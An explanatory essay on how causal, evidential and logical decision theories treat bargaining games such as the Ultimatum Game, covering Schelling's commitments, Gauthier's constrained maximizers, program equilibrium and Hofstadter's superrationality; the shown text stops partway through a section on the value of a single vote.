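# How decision theories for agents that predict each other treat bargaining games

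## The Ultimatum Game and the decision theories applied to it

The Ultimatum Game is a bargaining game that two players play once. An experimenter puts up a sum of money, here $10, and one player, the Proposer, offers a split in whole dollars. The other player, the Responder, cannot make a counteroffer. If the Responder accepts, both players collect their shares, and if the Responder refuses, both get nothing.

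Economists use the game as the simplest model of dividing a gain that neither side can get without the other. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of the only used car for sale in a town, worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, and there are no competing offers to determine the price. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 is in effect offering the seller $1 out of $10.

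What a rational Responder should accept depends on what makes a choice rational, which is the subject of decision theory. Rival decision theories agree in most ordinary situations but disagree when one agent can predict another, or when two agents reason alike, because a choice then correlates with events it does not cause. Such correlations are common in bargaining, since each side tries to work out what the other would settle for. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, a tutorial on a reference website, opens with three standard conclusions that are disputed for this reason: a rational Responder takes $1, a single vote in a large election is worth very little, and the victim of an automatic blackmail mechanism should pay. Logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories in which an agent chooses the output of its own decision procedure, can imply a different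 conclusion in each case.

### Why the textbook answer is $1

Game theorists solve games of this kind by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working towards the first. The Responder decides last. If the offer is $3, accepting pays her $3 and refusing pays her nothing, so she accepts if she cares only about her own money. By the same reasoning, she accepts any offer of $1 or more and is indifferent to an offer of $0.

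The Proposer can follow this reasoning too, so he makes the lowest offer that the Responder will accept. If she would reject $0, he offers $1 and keeps $9. If she would accept $0, he keeps all $10. Osborne's (2004) textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* treats money as infinitely divisible, which leaves only the second solution. If the Responder rejects only an offer of zero, the Proposer has no best offer, because she would also accept half of any positive offer. When money has a smallest unit, both solutions are possible. Writers on LDT usually quote the $1 version.

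### The equilibria that backward induction discards

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. The Responder's strategy here is a rule that covers every offer she might receive. In one Nash equilibrium, the Proposer offers $5 and the Responder's rule is to refuse only offers below $5. The Proposer would get nothing if he offered less, and he would keep less if he offered more. The Responder gets $5, and no other rule would earn her more given his offer.

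The same argument works for every whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10. If her rule is to refuse anything below $9, for example, the equilibrium offer is $9. There is also an equilibrium with no deal, in which she refuses every offer and he offers $0.

The generous equilibria require that the Responder would really follow her rule, as she would if she had given it beforehand to a referee to enforce. Without the referee, the Proposer can offer $1, and the Responder must then choose between $1 and nothing. Osborne therefore uses a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium. A subgame is the rest of the game from some decision point onwards, and a set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. "Refuse anything below $5" fails in the subgame that follows an offer of $1, where the Responder does better by accepting.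 Ozdaglar (2005), in *Lecture 14*, notes from a course at MIT, points out more generally that some Nash equilibria depend on threats nobody would believe.

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where no player can be made better off without making another worse off. All eleven ways of dividing the $10 are on it, so efficiency doesn't favor one division over another. The disagreement point is what each player gets if bargaining fails, here $0 apiece, and it is the only outcome off the frontier. Both players want to avoid it, but their interests are opposed over how to divide the money.

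The Prisoner's Dilemma poses nearly the reverse problem. Two players choose, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 2 rather than 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it is off the Pareto frontier because both players would prefer the 3 each they get from mutual cooperation. The difficulty is reaching the frontier, whereas in the Ultimatum Game nearly every equilibrium is already on it and the difficulty is choosing among them. A real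 negotiation can involve both problems. For instance, if two players bargain over how to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, the natural disagreement point is the 2 each they get from mutual defection.

### Three ways to calculate the value of a choice

Under causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and LDT, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theories differ in which probability they use.

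In notation close to Arbital's, o is an outcome, U(o) is its value to the agent, s is what the agent has observed, and a is an act. A policy π assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Q is the agent's decision procedure, the whole computation that selects an act based on what the agent knows.

| Theory | Quantity to maximise | What the probability conditions on |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Σ U(o) · P(o ∣ s, a), over acts a | The observation s, and the news that the act is a |
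| CDT | Σ U(o) · P(o ∣ s, do(a)), over acts a | The observation s, and an intervention that sets the act to a |
| LDT | Σ U(o) · P(Q = π ▷ o), over policies π; the agent then does π(s) | The supposition that Q outputs π; s only picks out which part of π to carry out |

The EDT agent treats its own act as evidence and chooses the act that would be the best news. Most philosophers think this relies on the wrong kind of conditional. Arbital illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. It is nearly certain that if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, since Kennedy was shot. It does not follow that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have. Causal decision theorists want the second kind of conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the principle as attending to an act's causal influence on a state and ignoring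 its value as evidence for that state. The do(a) in the formula, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, makes this precise. It means setting the act to a in a graph of causes and effects, recomputing everything downstream of it, and leaving everything else unchanged.

The LDT agent also performs surgery on a model of the world, but it sets the output of its decision procedure. It then changes whatever depends on that output: its own act, the acts of any copies of it, and the predictions of anyone who has modelled it well. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to the same sum. Logical dependence is this kind of link between two choices.

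CDT recommends a different choice from the other two theories in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before leaving, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take B alone. The agent may take B alone or both boxes.

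For the EDT agent, taking B alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so it takes B alone. The CDT agent reasons that its act does not affect the contents of B. Taking both adds $1,000 whatever the chance that B is full, so it takes both, and it usually finds B empty. The LDT agent calculates the same values as the EDT agent, but for a different reason. The prediction came from a model of its procedure, so a different output would have meant a different prediction.

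A case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms shows that the reason matters. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The plain EDT agent gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and LDT agents smoke, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning and their choice does not affect whether they have it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that agents following some refined versions of EDT smoke too, but those agents also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

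LDT differs from the other theories on Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a ride to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Death would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. In Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else*, both characters are entirely selfish, so honour and gratitude do not enter the calculation.

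Once in the city, the CDT traveller sees nothing to gain by paying. The EDT traveller doesn't either, because she already knows she is safe and paying would only indicate that she had lost $1,000. Each can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. The LDT traveller treats her decision in the city as also determining what the driver reads in her face. She pays because, if the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest promises, a policy of paying has an expected loss of about $11,000, compared with about $990,000 for a policy of not paying.

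The LDT family has three main members. In timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, the agent updates its beliefs on what it has observed, then chooses as if it determined the output of the abstract computation it runs. In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent skips this update. It picks the policy that looks best from its prior beliefs and follows it whatever it observes. Functional decision theory (FDT), from Yudkowsky and Soares, represents the choice as an intervention on the output of a mathematical function, in a graph that contains logical as well as causal links. The formula in their paper ranges over single acts, but they prefer a version that ranges over policies and say the difference matters in some multi-agent problems.

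### The offer on the table

A Responder who has been offered $1 is in much the same position as the traveller who has reached the city. The observation s in the EDT formula already includes the offer, so refusing may be evidence about the Responder but not about how much the Proposer would offer. An EDT agent therefore values accepting at $1 and refusing at $0. A CDT agent assigns the same values because the offer is in the past. Yudkowsky compares this to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An EDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind when box B is opaque, but takes both boxes when it can see the million in B.

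An updateless Responder chooses the policy that would have looked best before seeing the offer, given that the Proposer may have predicted her policy when he made it. Suppose that with probability q he predicts her policy and makes the offer that is most profitable to him, and that otherwise he assumes she is a textbook Responder and offers $1. Accepting any positive offer gets her $1 either way, while refusing anything below $5 gets her $5 with probability q and nothing otherwise. The second policy is better whenever q is above one in five. In that case she refuses an offer of $1, even though accepting it would leave her a dollar better off.

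She still takes the dollar if a die set the offer, or if the Proposer had no idea how she thinks, because her policy then has no influence on the amount. If the Proposer does predict her, how much she can hold out for is a separate question, and it is much harder to answer when he is updateless too.

It may be useful to be the kind of person who refuses a dollar in this way without the refusal itself being rational. Causal decision theorists such as James Joyce draw this distinction for the analogous choice in Newcomb's problem. They hold that the predictor rewards people for an irrational disposition, and that an agent standing in front of the boxes should still take both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, however the agent arrives at it. They add that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 behind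 if they could, and that agents who follow a good theory should not need to. Their main argument is that agents who follow FDT end up with more.

That last claim is correct for the problems they describe, where prediction is reliable and the comparison is an average over everyone who faces the problem. It will not persuade someone who thinks rationality concerns the best act for an agent who already knows her situation. On that view, a Responder offered $1 should take it. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about the standpoint from which to judge a choice.

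### What would follow if the procedure answered otherwise

There is no general account of how to reason from a logically false premise, which is a bigger problem for LDT than for CDT. The symbol ▷ in the LDT formula stands for what would follow if the agent's procedure had a certain output. But logic determines what a procedure outputs on a given input. If the Responder's procedure in fact outputs "accept", then "it outputs refuse" is false in the same way as 6288 + 1048 = 7337, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

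Arbital describes two partial methods. One adds "the procedure outputs π" as a premise in a proof system and derives what follows. This is precise enough to run as a computer program, but in some edge cases the derivations do not match the intended meaning. The other represents the procedure's output as a node in a Pearl-style graph and intervenes on it. This is enough for Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker, where the problem description specifies the links. But there is no general algorithm for drawing the graph, and it is unclear whether the method can handle anything more complicated than one algorithm running in two places.

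Yudkowsky and Soares call finding these links from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, noting that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may well be false. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the mathematician does not yet know that the conjecture is false, whereas an agent may be able to work out its own output before it has finished deciding. In bargaining, a Proposer's offer clearly depends on the Responder's policy if he is known to simulate her code. If he is a stranger with a rough idea of how people think, the extent of that dependence has to be guessed, and in the example above that guess, the number q, determines whether she should refuse.

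### Sequential rationality and CDT

Arbital traces the textbook answers, including the $1, to causal decision theory (CDT), and game theorists do reason in a similar way. They call a strategy sequentially rational if it is the best available at every point where the player has to move, given what she believes at that point. To check this, they vary one player's strategy and hold the others' fixed, much as a CDT agent holds fixed whatever its act does not cause.

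CDT still differs from subgame perfection because it is a rule for one agent with given beliefs, and does not by itself supply the Proposer's belief that the Responder will take $1. Subgame perfection supplies that belief because it is a condition on all the players' strategies together. Two EDT players who each know that the other follows EDT also reach the $1 answer. Osborne derives it without choosing between CDT and EDT, assuming only that the Responder prefers some money to none and decides after she has seen the offer. If she instead has an earlier move in which she can bind herself to a rule, backward induction leads to a different split.

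## Commitments and programs that condition on each other, 1960 to 2004

A Responder can get more than $1 by making it costly for herself to accept $1. Suppose she signs an enforceable bet with a third party, under which she loses $10 if she accepts less than $9, and shows the Proposer the contract before he makes his offer. Accepting $8 would now leave her with a net loss of $2, so she would refuse it, and he knows this. He therefore offers $9 and keeps $1. Backward induction, which gave her $1 in the original game, gives her $9 once the game includes the bet.

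### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining around moves of this kind in a 1956 essay, reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. At any higher price, he would lose the bet and spend more than $21,000 in total. The seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale, and the buyer has gained by making his own options worse. Schelling concluded that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, because when one side cannot back down, only the other can concede.

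The commitment works only if the other side learns of it in time and believes it. It also fails if both sides commit to incompatible demands, because they then lose a deal both wanted. This gives each side a reason to commit first, and there is a separate literature on the resulting contests.

Few bargainers can sign a bet like the buyer's, but many would lose something by backing down. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023, *Review of Economic Studies*) lists several such losses. A politician who retreats from a public demand may lose votes, a union official who concedes may lose his job (an example from Schelling), and almost anyone can lose face. When Canada and the United States negotiated over Arctic waters in the 1980s, Canada's public claim to sovereignty left its negotiators little room for compromise until they sidestepped the sovereignty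 question in a later round.

In Dutta's model, two players divide a fixed sum, here $10. They announce demands at the same time, and if the demands total $10 or less, each player gets what she asked for. If they total more, each player either sticks to her demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves her. In the simplest version, a player who accepts pays a penalty of k times the amount by which the two demands exceed $10. If both stick, they start a new round, and both would rather have the money sooner.

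Demanding everything does not work in this model, because an extreme demand strengthens the opponent's commitment. Suppose the players are expected to agree that player 1 gets the full $10. Player 2 can raise her demand from nothing to a few cents. She is certain to stick to it, because conceding would leave her with nothing and a penalty to pay. Player 1 would rather give up those cents and pay the small penalty than wait another round.

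Dutta's sharpest results are for players who know each other well enough to avoid any equilibrium that both would want to renegotiate. Such players agree immediately. If they are equally patient, with penalty rates k₁ and k₂, the ratio of player 2's share to player 1's lies between k₂/(1 + k₁) and (1 + k₂)/k₁. The table shows these bounds applied to the $10.

| Player 1's rate | Player 2's rate | Player 1's share |
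|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $3.33 to $6.67 |
| 10 | 10 | $4.76 to $5.24 |
| 20 | 10 | $6.45 to $6.77 |

Doubling player 1's penalty gets her more money, as Schelling's argument implies. Raising both penalties narrows the range of divisions, and as they grow without limit at a fixed ratio, only one division remains. For equally patient players with linear payoffs, the shares are then proportional to the penalties. This is a case of the Kalai solution (after the economist Ehud Kalai), which keeps the players' gains in a fixed ratio.

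If retreat is impossible, however, any division that uses up the whole $10 can again be an equilibrium. Dutta's unique answer depends on the players having a little room to back down and knowing each other's penalties, which the model takes as given. Who gets more in the model therefore depends on who would lose more by conceding.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

A bet needs someone to enforce it, and the philosopher David Gauthier asked whether a person could do as well through her character alone. *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two kinds of agent in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma. A straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for him given what the others do. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with people she recognises as having the same disposition, and to defect against everyone else.

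If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximizers would do better than straightforward maximizers, since they would cooperate with each other and straightforward maximizers would not. Gauthier assumed only that people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but make mistakes. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population and p the probability that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one and cooperates while he defects.

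With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs set out earlier, the expected payoffs from meeting a random member of the population are:

- For a constrained maximizer, 2 + rp − 2(1 − r)q
- For a straightforward maximizer, 2 + 3rq

The constrained disposition does better when p/q is greater than 3 + 2(1 − r)/r. This means p has to be more than five times q if half the population is constrained, and more than 21 times q if only one person in ten is. Gauthier's case for the disposition therefore depends on how well people can detect each other's dispositions and on how many others already have the constrained one.

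His constrained maximizer also insists on terms that are close to fair. Gauthier argued that someone willing to cooperate on any terms that beat no deal would invite others to take nearly all of the gain. To define fair terms, he proposed the rule of minimax relative concession. Each party first claims the most it could get without leaving anyone else worse off than with no agreement. Its relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up:

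(claim − share) / (claim − no-agreement payoff)

The parties then choose the division that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. For the $10, both players claim $10 and the rule gives each $5. The shares can also be unequal. If the Responder could receive no more than $6, she would claim $6 and the Proposer $10. He would get $6.25 and she would get $3.75, so each would concede 37.5 per cent of his or her possible gain. Gauthier also adjusted the no-agreement payoffs to exclude anything a party had gained by making another worse off.

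The main objection is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a well-known example, adapted from Schelling, in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence is not. Similarly, a critic can agree that a constrained maximizer benefits from her disposition and still say that she would do better to defect once her partner has cooperated.

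Gauthier replied that the standard of rationality applies first to dispositions. On his account, a disposition is rational if no other disposition would lead to choices that bring more utility, and a choice is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. This reply assumes the standard that the critic disputes, as does the later defence of functional decision theory.

Gauthier later narrowed the claim. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Someone who keeps a promise after receiving the benefit passes this test. A Responder who planned to refuse low offers and is then offered $1 fails it, because refusing leaves her with nothing, whereas she would have had the dollar if she had never adopted the plan. An updateless agent who judged the plan worthwhile beforehand would still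 refuse.

### Programs that recognise their own text

Gauthier's definition is circular, because a constrained maximizer cooperates with people who are disposed to cooperate with people like her. It also does not specify how she recognises them. Program games remove both problems by having each player submit a computer program to play for her, which can read the other player's source code before it acts.

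In a 1984 report, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, the economist Preston McAfee described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. J. V. Howard published the same idea in 1988.

McAfee's program reproduces its own text using a technique programmers call a quine. It stores a template of its code with one gap in it. When it runs, it fills the gap with a quotation of the template, which produces its complete text. This way, it doesn't have to store a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. The program then compares its text with the other program's, character by character. The comparison always finishes, so the program always produces an answer, and it never cooperates with a program that defects.

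*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defined these games in general terms and called a set of submitted programs a program equilibrium if no player gains by switching programs alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of McAfee's program form such an equilibrium. Both cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the remaining copy defects and the player who switched gets at most 2.

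The players meet only once, and the payoffs are the usual ones. A player would still do better by defecting if the other's action stayed fixed, but changing her program changes what the other program does. In Gauthier's terms, q is zero because the program cooperates only with its copies, and p is one if both players submit the same text. Gauthier's critics also have less to object to, since a player makes no further choice after submitting her program. A causal decision theorist would consider it rational to submit this program if she expected the other player to submit it too.

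### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz went on to identify every payoff that a program equilibrium can give. The result depends on each player's threat value, which is the lowest payoff that the other players can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. Write uᵢ for player i's expected payoff, sᵢ for her strategy and s₋ᵢ for the strategies of the others, which may be random. Her threat value is then

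vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of [ max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ]

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player's threat value is 2, since the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best reply to that is to defect too. By the theorem, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when some set of strategies produces it and no player gets less than her threat value.

To prove that all these payoffs are possible, Tennenholtz wrote one program for all the players to submit. It contains a target strategy for each player and a punishment to use against each player. The program checks whether everyone else submitted the same text. If so, it plays the target strategy of the player it represents. If one player submitted something different, it plays its part in holding that player to her threat value. A player therefore gains nothing by switching, provided the target strategies already give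 her at least that much. With two players, nobody can end up with less than her threat value, because she can always submit a program that ignores her opponent and plays her safest random strategy, which guarantees her that value.

The name "folk theorem" comes from similar results about repeated games, where players can punish a defection in later rounds. A program game has only one round, so the punishment happens in the same round as the defection.

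The theorem assumes that each player has finitely many actions in the original game and that every program halts, which Tennenholtz ensured by using a language without loops. The programs may choose their actions at random, but they do so independently, so payoffs that players could reach only by coordinating on a shared random signal do not count as feasible. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes this restriction explicit when restating the theorem.

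Even under these conditions, the theorem allows very uneven outcomes. Suppose the row player in the Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperates and the column player cooperates two times in three. The row player then averages 2, no more than she would get from mutual defection, and the column player averages about 3.67. This too is a program equilibrium, because the row player cannot get more than 2 by submitting a different program.

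### Every division of the $10

The theorem applies to the Ultimatum Game if the Proposer's program chooses an offer and the Responder's program chooses a rule for accepting or refusing every possible offer. Either player can leave the other with nothing, the Proposer by offering $0 and the Responder by refusing every offer. Both threat values are therefore zero, so the theorem allows any division of the money.

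A program for any particular division is easy to write. Choose a whole number x from 0 to 10. Both players submit the same text, which does the following:

| | When it plays as Proposer | When it plays as Responder |
|---|---|---|
| The other text is identical | Offer $x | Accept $x and refuse anything else |
| The other text differs | Offer $0 | Refuse every offer |

If both players submit this program, the Responder gets $x and the Proposer gets $10 − x. If the Proposer submits anything else, the Responder's program refuses every offer and the Proposer gets nothing. If the Responder submits anything else, the Proposer's program offers her $0 and she gets nothing. Neither can gain by switching, so the two copies are an equilibrium. The argument is the same whether x is 1, 5 or 9.

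All eleven divisions were already Nash equilibria of the original game, but backward induction eliminated most of them. In the program game, the Responder has no decision left to make when a low offer arrives. Her program is written to refuse it, and the Proposer's program could read that code before making an offer.

Program equilibria also include outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the original game, and some of these waste money. Suppose the matching programs offer $5 and accept it only 40 per cent of the time. Each player then expects $2, and on average $6 of the $10 is lost. In the original game, the Responder could do better by always accepting the $5. But if she submits a program that always accepts, the Proposer's program finds that the texts differ and offers her $0. Both players would prefer that they both submit a program that always accepts the $5, but neither can gain by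 switching to it alone.

Letting the programs read each other therefore makes more outcomes possible, but the players still have to choose the same x, and the definition of program equilibrium does not indicate which x a player should expect the other to choose. If one submits the program for $5 and the other submits the program for $6, the texts differ and both get nothing, much as they would if they had made incompatible commitments of Schelling's kind.

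### Why identical code is a fragile test

Two players who agree on $5 can still end up with nothing if one of them adds a comment to her program, because the texts no longer match, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs would also defect against each other if one were in C++ and the other in Python. Cooper and colleagues raise the case of someone from a different community who writes a slightly different version of the same program. Each version would treat the other as a defector.

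The programs compare texts, but the players care about behaviour, and programs with different texts can behave alike. Ignoring comments and spaces would solve the easiest cases, but both programs would have to ignore the same things. No general procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave alike. Comparing behaviour is also circular, because what each program does depends on its verdict about the other. Nakayama extended Howard's self-recognising program so that it also recognises programs that are similar to it in a defined sense. Other researchers stopped comparing texts and designed programs that prove facts about their opponents or simulate them.

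### Programs that can see only part of each other

People and institutions rarely have access to each other's complete decision procedures. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to program equilibrium when each program receives only a belief about its opponent, a probability for each program the opponent might be. The belief depends on which program the opponent submitted, but different programs may produce the same belief. The setting is Tennenholtz's when every program produces its own distinct and certain belief, and it is in effect the original game when all programs produce the same belief, since the belief then gives a program no information about its opponent.

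Duclaux and colleagues prove that seeing something about an opponent's program may not affect the equilibrium outcomes if what is visible isn't tied to what the program will do. Suppose that whatever program a player submits, she could replace it with one that looks the same to her opponent but takes any action she likes. They call these replacements undetectable deviations. If both players have them, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player randomises are exactly those of the original game's Nash equilibria without randomisation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is then no longer an equilibrium, because a player could swap a cooperative program for a defecting one that looks the same, and the other program would go on cooperating.

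Duclaux and colleagues also calculated how much transparency is needed for cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight available programs. They measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. The programs cooperated only if they assigned at least a certain probability, called the caution level, to facing an opponent they would cooperate with. One type of signal reflected how similarly two programs behave, and the other how similar their code is.

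| Caution level | Signal | Lowest transparency with a fully cooperative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Similarity of code | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | Similarity of behaviour | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | Similarity of behaviour | 0.48 |
| 1 | Either | 1 |

At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. These thresholds depend on the payoffs and the eight programs, so the exact values matter less than the pattern. Some of the outcomes also depend on which answer is assumed to an unresolved question in logic about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite answer, high transparency still sustains full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether raising transparency always preserves the equilibria that exist at lower levels.

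Transparency between programs matters less in bargaining over money than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both players in the $10 game name a share at the same time, and each gets that share if the two add up to no more than $10. Every exact division is a Nash equilibrium, because asking for more leaves both players with nothing and asking for less yields less money. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium without randomisation remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, as long as the players submit programs that always take the equilibrium actions. So with no transparency, mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but all eleven divisions of the $10 remain equilibria.

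## Cooperation and voting among similar reasoners

People cannot read each other's source code, but someone may still expect others to reason much as she does. Her own choice is then evidence about theirs, even if nobody can communicate or punish a defector. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested this idea in 1983 with a game he ran by mail and telephone for his column in *Scientific American*.

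### Hofstadter's twenty players

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes writing to twenty friends and asking each to choose one move, C for cooperate or D for defect, to play in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. A cooperator would get $3 for every other cooperator and nothing for the defectors. A defector would get $5 for every cooperator and $1 for every other defector. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, and a lone defector would get $95. He told the players to maximise their own winnings and not to consult anyone.

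Several players said they defected because a player always gets more by doing so if the other nineteen choices are fixed. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem but could not see how his choice would affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, known for showing how well cooperative strategies do when the game is repeated, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate, but only six players did, and they got $15 each, while the fourteen who defected got $43 each. Arbital reverses the two counts, apparently by mistake, since it also reports that five of the first seven replies were to defect.

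### How many players have to choose alike

Suppose k players, including the one deciding, reason so similarly that they will all make the same choice. Of the others, m cooperate whatever the group does, and the rest defect.

- If the group cooperates, each member gets 3(k − 1 + m).
- If the group defects, each member gets 5m + (19 − m), or 19 + 4m.

A group of k similar reasoners does better by cooperating when 3k > m + 22, where m is the number of cooperators outside the group. Each outside cooperator makes defecting more attractive, because there is one more person to exploit. A group of seven never does better by cooperating, a group of eight does if nobody outside it cooperates, and a group of eleven does whatever the others do.

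The six cooperators in Hofstadter's game would have earned more by defecting, $19 each, even if they had been certain to choose alike. The fourteen defectors would have earned $57 each if they had all cooperated.

The cooperators did not reason alike. Chris Morgan flipped a coin, and Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. The defectors' reasons were much more similar. Scott Buresh came close to Hofstadter's argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting would pay him about three times as much as cooperating. He used his own inclination as evidence about the others but treated their choices as independent of his final decision.

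The similarity does not have to be perfect. If a player thinks each of the others will match her choice with probability c, whichever choice she makes, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3c > c + 5(1 − c), which means c must be above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The threshold depends on the payoffs. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, a paper that applies evidential decision theory to voting, uses a version of the dilemma from the philosopher David Lewis. Mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each, mutual defection pays $1,000 each, and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the other player does. An EDT agent then cooperates if the chance of a match is above 50.05 per cent.

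### Superrationality

Hofstadter made a stronger argument that does not depend on estimating the size of a group. If reasoning alone determines the right answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Then either all players cooperate and get $57 each, or all defect and get $19 each, and every player prefers the first outcome. He called players superrational if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on.

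Hofstadter thought the argument would hold even if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes. A pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 now expects that the other pupils wrote 39 too, although her correction has no effect on what they wrote. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies this comparison between choosing and calculating as the core insight of timeless decision theory.

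A causal decision theorist can agree that all rational players give the same answer and still think that the answer is to defect. Hofstadter's comparison of the two outcomes also has the same problem with logically false premises as LDT, since correct reasoning can lead to only one of them. A more practical problem is that his friends, though intelligent, did not all give the same answer. LDT can allow for this by counting only the k players whose choices depend on the same reasoning, and a superrational group is the special case in which k is twenty.

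Players who reason alike need not all do the same thing. In Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, twenty people learn that one of them can win $1 billion by sending a telegram, but nobody wins if two or more send one. If they all send a telegram or all refrain, nobody wins. Their best shared plan is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. This gives about a 38 per cent chance that exactly one person sends a telegram, so each has a little under a 2 per cent chance of winning.

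Someone who rolls a die to decide whether to send a telegram may be tempted to send one even when the roll means she shouldn't, because she will certainly win nothing otherwise. Hofstadter answered that a person who ignores the roll never really decided to follow it. An updateless agent would follow it for a similar reason, since doing so was the best plan before the roll.

Similarity can also undermine cooperation. In a game proposed by the mathematician Bob Wolf, each of twenty people can push a button and receive $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is worthwhile only if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10 per cent. If they act independently, each has to be at least 89 per cent likely to refrain.

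A player who notices a slight hesitation in herself has reason to think the others are hesitating too, which makes pushing more attractive to all of them. Hofstadter called this reverberant doubt and thought clever players might be more vulnerable to it than slow ones. It arises because each player thinks the others are similar enough to share her hesitation but might still choose differently. If the players were certain to choose alike, they would all refrain.

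### What a single vote is worth

In a large election, even a small fraction of the voters is a large group, so an argument from similarity has more to work with than it had among Hofstadter's friends. The standard calculation considers only one vote. *Projecting Confidence*, *Projecting Confidence* (2021) being a study of how election forecasts affect the public, states the usual rule that a person should vote if

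P × B + D > C

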